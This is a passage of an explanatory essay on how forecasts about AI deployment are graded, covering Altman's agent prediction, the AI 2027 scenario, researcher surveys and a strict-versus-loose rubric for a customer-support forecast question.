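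Brooks applies the same rule to the executives' predictions as to his own. Under his strict rule, his taxi prediction passes and all 18 of theirs fail. His would fail under the loose rule, while a few of theirs might pass.

### Agents that "join the workforce"

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the best-known forecast about AI agents in a blog post on January 6, 2025, according to NDTV's *AI Agents In Workforce This Year?* (2025). Altman wrote that in 2025 the first agents may "join the workforce" and "materially change the output of companies", in the words quoted by Newport, in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*

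Read literally, the forecast can't fail, because it says only that something "may" happen. Graders have sensibly ignored that word. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks the forecast as missed, and Newport's title assumes it failed. The best evidence that it failed comes from Stanford's AI Index, which found that the share of businesses using agents was still in single digits in nearly every department, according to The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026).

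Altman wrote about the *first* agents, so a few would be enough to satisfy the first half of his forecast. By September 2025, Claude Code was earning money at a rate of more than $500 million a year, which is evidence that many programmers were giving agents real work. On a loose reading, then, the first half came true. The second half, about companies' output, has much less support. METR's trial in early 2025 found that AI slowed experienced developers down, and low adoption makes a large effect across the economy unlikely. A grader who requires both halves to hold at more than a handful of software companies should mark the forecast wrong.

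OpenAI's chief product officer, Kevin Weil, gave more specific examples soon afterwards, such as agents that book hotel rooms. Whether these predictions pass also depends on whether the grader requires a working product or widespread use. OpenAI released an agent in July 2025 with an animation of it booking a trip, but few people adopted it.

### The agents in "AI 2027"

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) told a detailed story of how AI might develop through 2027 and made many specific predictions. They later added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people), and that their median estimates were somewhat later. If such AI doesn't arrive in 2027, that alone won't show that their forecast was unreasonable.

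*AI 2027* predicted that in mid-2025 companies would advertise agents as a "personal assistant", but that the agents would "struggle to get widespread usage" and be "in practice unreliable". It also predicted that coding agents would start to work more like employees and take instructions through workplace chat programs. Members of the group that made these predictions graded them in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and found them broadly accurate, citing evidence that included OpenAI's July agent and Claude Code's revenue. The graders hadn't seen especially heavy use of agents through chat programs, but they passed that prediction because its "spirit" was correct, where a strict grader would have marked the detail wrong.

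The forecasters graded their own predictions and had set no numerical thresholds for "widespread" or "unreliable", but outsiders mostly agree with their assessment. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) describes enormous progress in coding and research agents and a "lackluster" commercial rollout. FutureSearch (2026), whose forecasters had expected slower progress than the scenario described, found many of the scenario's predictions "scarily close" to reality a year later.

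For the numerical predictions, AI Futures Project calculated a pace of progress. If the scenario predicted that a measure would rise by some amount in six months and it took twelve, the pace is 0.5. The overall pace for 2025 was about 0.65, but this figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. The group averaged within categories first, because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power. A simple average of all the predictions gives 0.75, and the median is 0.84.

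One score depends on whether the forecast is taken to be the forecasters' model or the graph they published, which contained an error. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the line on the graph. The 1.04 figure is useful for judging the model, but 0.66 is the fairer grade for the forecast because readers saw the graph.

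By mid-2026 the group's estimate had risen to 70–90% of the predicted pace, according to *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026). Part of the increase may come from dropping the mid-2025 benchmark predictions and the late-2025 predictions about computing power. One of the dropped benchmark predictions was that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85%, but it rose to only 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. Dropping old predictions makes sense for estimating how fast AI is moving now, but it can make the forecasters' record look better than it is.

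Dates and test versions can also affect whether a forecast is judged correct. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outsider's review of the scenario after six months, covers its August 2025 prediction for a computer-use benchmark. An agent beat the predicted score on October 3, on a revised version of the benchmark. The prediction is wrong if the date is strict, but nearly right if two months don't matter and the reviewer was correct to believe that the two versions are equally hard.

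These measures are mostly indirect evidence about deployment. Revenue is the most direct, and OpenAI's reached about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. But revenue doesn't show whether agents work without constant correction, because customers also pay for agents that need it.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys of AI researchers cover feasibility rather than deployment. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. It gave the same chance for every occupation by 2116.

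The gap is strange because occupations consist of tasks. Grace and colleagues don't know what causes it, but it may arise because respondents estimated dates for particular jobs, such as surgeon, just before they answered the question about all occupations. The gap has narrowed but not closed. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* introduces a survey from December 2024, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports its dates as 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations. Only about 10% of the invited researchers replied, and the sample probably underrepresents staff at the leading AI companies.

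Grace and colleagues told respondents to "Think feasibility, not adoption" for both questions, so the gap between the dates should not reflect the decades companies would need to automate every job. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) mistakenly describes the later date as requiring "economic deployment". Someone who relied on that description could wait decades too long before declaring the forecast right.

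The survey also covered 39 specific tasks, including providing telephone banking services. A task counts as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system for it within a year "if they chose to". A successful system would show that a task is feasible, but the lack of one wouldn't show that it's infeasible, because perhaps no laboratory tried. A grader also can't judge whether a machine could do the job from the fact that a bank still employs people to answer its phones.

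The wording of a question affects the forecasts as well as the grades. Grace and colleagues asked in two ways when machines would outperform people at every task. When they asked for the year in which the chance would reach 50%, the answer was 17 years away. When they named several years and asked for the chance by each one, the answers implied that it would reach 50% in 34 years.

### Forecasts that were too slow

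The December 2024 survey also asked when AI would solve a major unsolved mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. The median answer was about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to one of these problems, the Navier–Stokes problem (*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, 2026). The researchers expected a solution to take 29 years and it took less than two, so their forecast was wrong under any reasonable rule for scoring it.

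Todd gives several more examples, including one of his own forecasts. In 2025 he predicted that the best score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, would be 32% at the end of 2026. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025, and it was 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting geopolitical events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it passed $100 billion in July.

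Forecasts about everyday work were closer. Most forecasters expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. Most also expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and Todd considers them right so far. He found that AI company leaders were the main group that expected progress too soon. Developments they expected within six months generally took six to 18 months.

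So it isn't very useful to say that people generally overestimate or underestimate AI. Forecasters badly underestimated how well models would do in mathematics, while Altman and the car executives expected too much, too soon, from systems working among ordinary customers and colleagues.

### How real forecast questions were settled

Organizers of forecasting surveys try to avoid these disputes by writing the scoring rule into the question. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) collected predictions from 421 people. One question asked for the best score by December 31, 2025, on "the original 7 RE-Bench tasks", a set of machine learning problems from METR. The word "original" prevents an argument over which tasks count if METR later adds easier or harder ones.

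Respondents to the same survey predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would be 88% by the end of 2025, but it was 81%. They overestimated progress on that benchmark but underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyzes the full results. The benchmark question was easy to settle because the score was published, but the score is weak evidence about deployment. METR found that many changes that pass the tests aren't good enough to merge.

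When there is no agreed measurement, organizers may settle a question by opinion. The Forecasting Research Institute runs LEAP, a panel of experts who make repeated forecasts about AI. It asked them what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had most closely followed a scenario of "rapid" progress. The average answer was 23%. According to a comment on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute first reported this as a 23% probability of the scenario, then corrected it after outside criticism. The average share differs from a probability because it would be 23% if every expert were certain that 23 in 100 colleagues would choose the rapid scenario, or if every expert saw a 23% chance that all of them would choose it and a 77% chance that none would.

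Scoring forecasts also requires a rule for partial successes. The annual State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own forecasts as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Its success rate is 48% if partial hits get no credit, 57% if they get half credit, and 67% if they get full credit.

### What a question about deployment must fix

A question about deployment has to specify the system, the task, the operating domain, the permitted human help, the scale, the duration, the source of evidence and the date. The forecasts above usually gave a date but left out most of the rest. Altman named no task or scale, and Brooks didn't specify how much human help a driverless taxi could have.

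The forecaster should settle these details before anyone knows the outcome. If someone else settles them later, the result may be a different forecast. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* turned Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" by early 2027 into a testable claim and gave it a probability of about 6%. This is useful, but the 6% applies to Redwood Research's version, and Anthropic might have chosen different criteria.

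People who write forecasting questions can easily forget to specify where the evidence to settle them will come from. A question about how often robotaxis need remote help would be precise, but nobody could settle it while the companies keep the figures secret. The question should also state how it will be resolved if the evidence never appears.

The forecast "AI agents will do customer support by 2028" is ambiguous even about the date, since "by 2028" could mean before the year begins or before it ends. People could settle this version: "From July 1 to December 31, 2027, will AI agents at ten or more of the 50 largest US online retailers correctly resolve at least 80% of written customer requests without human help?" This table defines the terms and compares them with a loose rule.

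| What to fix | Loose rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|
| System | Anything its seller calls an AI agent | Software that finds the order, makes the decision and carries it out; model updates allowed |
| Task | Replying to customers | Settling the request, including paying or refusing refunds |
| Operating domain | Any requests | All written requests in English from US customers about orders, deliveries and refunds |
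| Human help | Any amount | None on at least 80% of requests, counting the vendor's staff as well as the retailer's |
| Scale | One company | Ten of the 50 largest US online retailers by 2026 sales |
| Duration | One day | Six months in a row |
| Evidence | A company's announcement | An outside audit of 1,000 random settled requests per retailer, with a lower confidence bound of at least 90% correct |
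| Date | December 31, 2027 | December 31, 2027, with audits finished by June 30, 2028 |

Under the strict rule, a retailer that refuses an audit doesn't count towards the ten, and the organizers cancel the question if fewer than 30 retailers agree to be audited.

In one hypothetical outcome, 40 of the 50 retailers use agents for customer support at the end of 2027, and 35 of them agree to an audit. At 12 of the 35, the agents settled 85% of requests over the six months without passing them to the retailer's clerks, and their decisions were accurate enough. But at eight of those 12, the vendor's staff approved every refund over $50. These refunds made up 10% of all requests, so the agents at those eight retailers settled only 75% without human help.

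The forecast is right under the loose rule but wrong under the strict one, which only four retailers meet. If the strict rule ignored help from the vendor's staff, 12 retailers would qualify and the forecast would be right. The result depends on how the rule treats human help, as it does for Brooks and Waymo.

The loose version is too easy to be worth asking, since companies already sell agents that reply to customers. But a strict version can be unfair to people who forecast "yes", because every added requirement makes "no" more likely. A forecast with five independent requirements, each 80% likely to be met, has only a 33% chance of coming true. A skeptic who writes the question can therefore win by adding requirements. The organizers could avoid this by asking separately about one, ten and 25 retailers, and by publishing the count under each definition of human help. A retailer deciding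 whether to buy an agent would learn more from "four retailers, or 12 if help from the vendor's staff doesn't count" than from "no".
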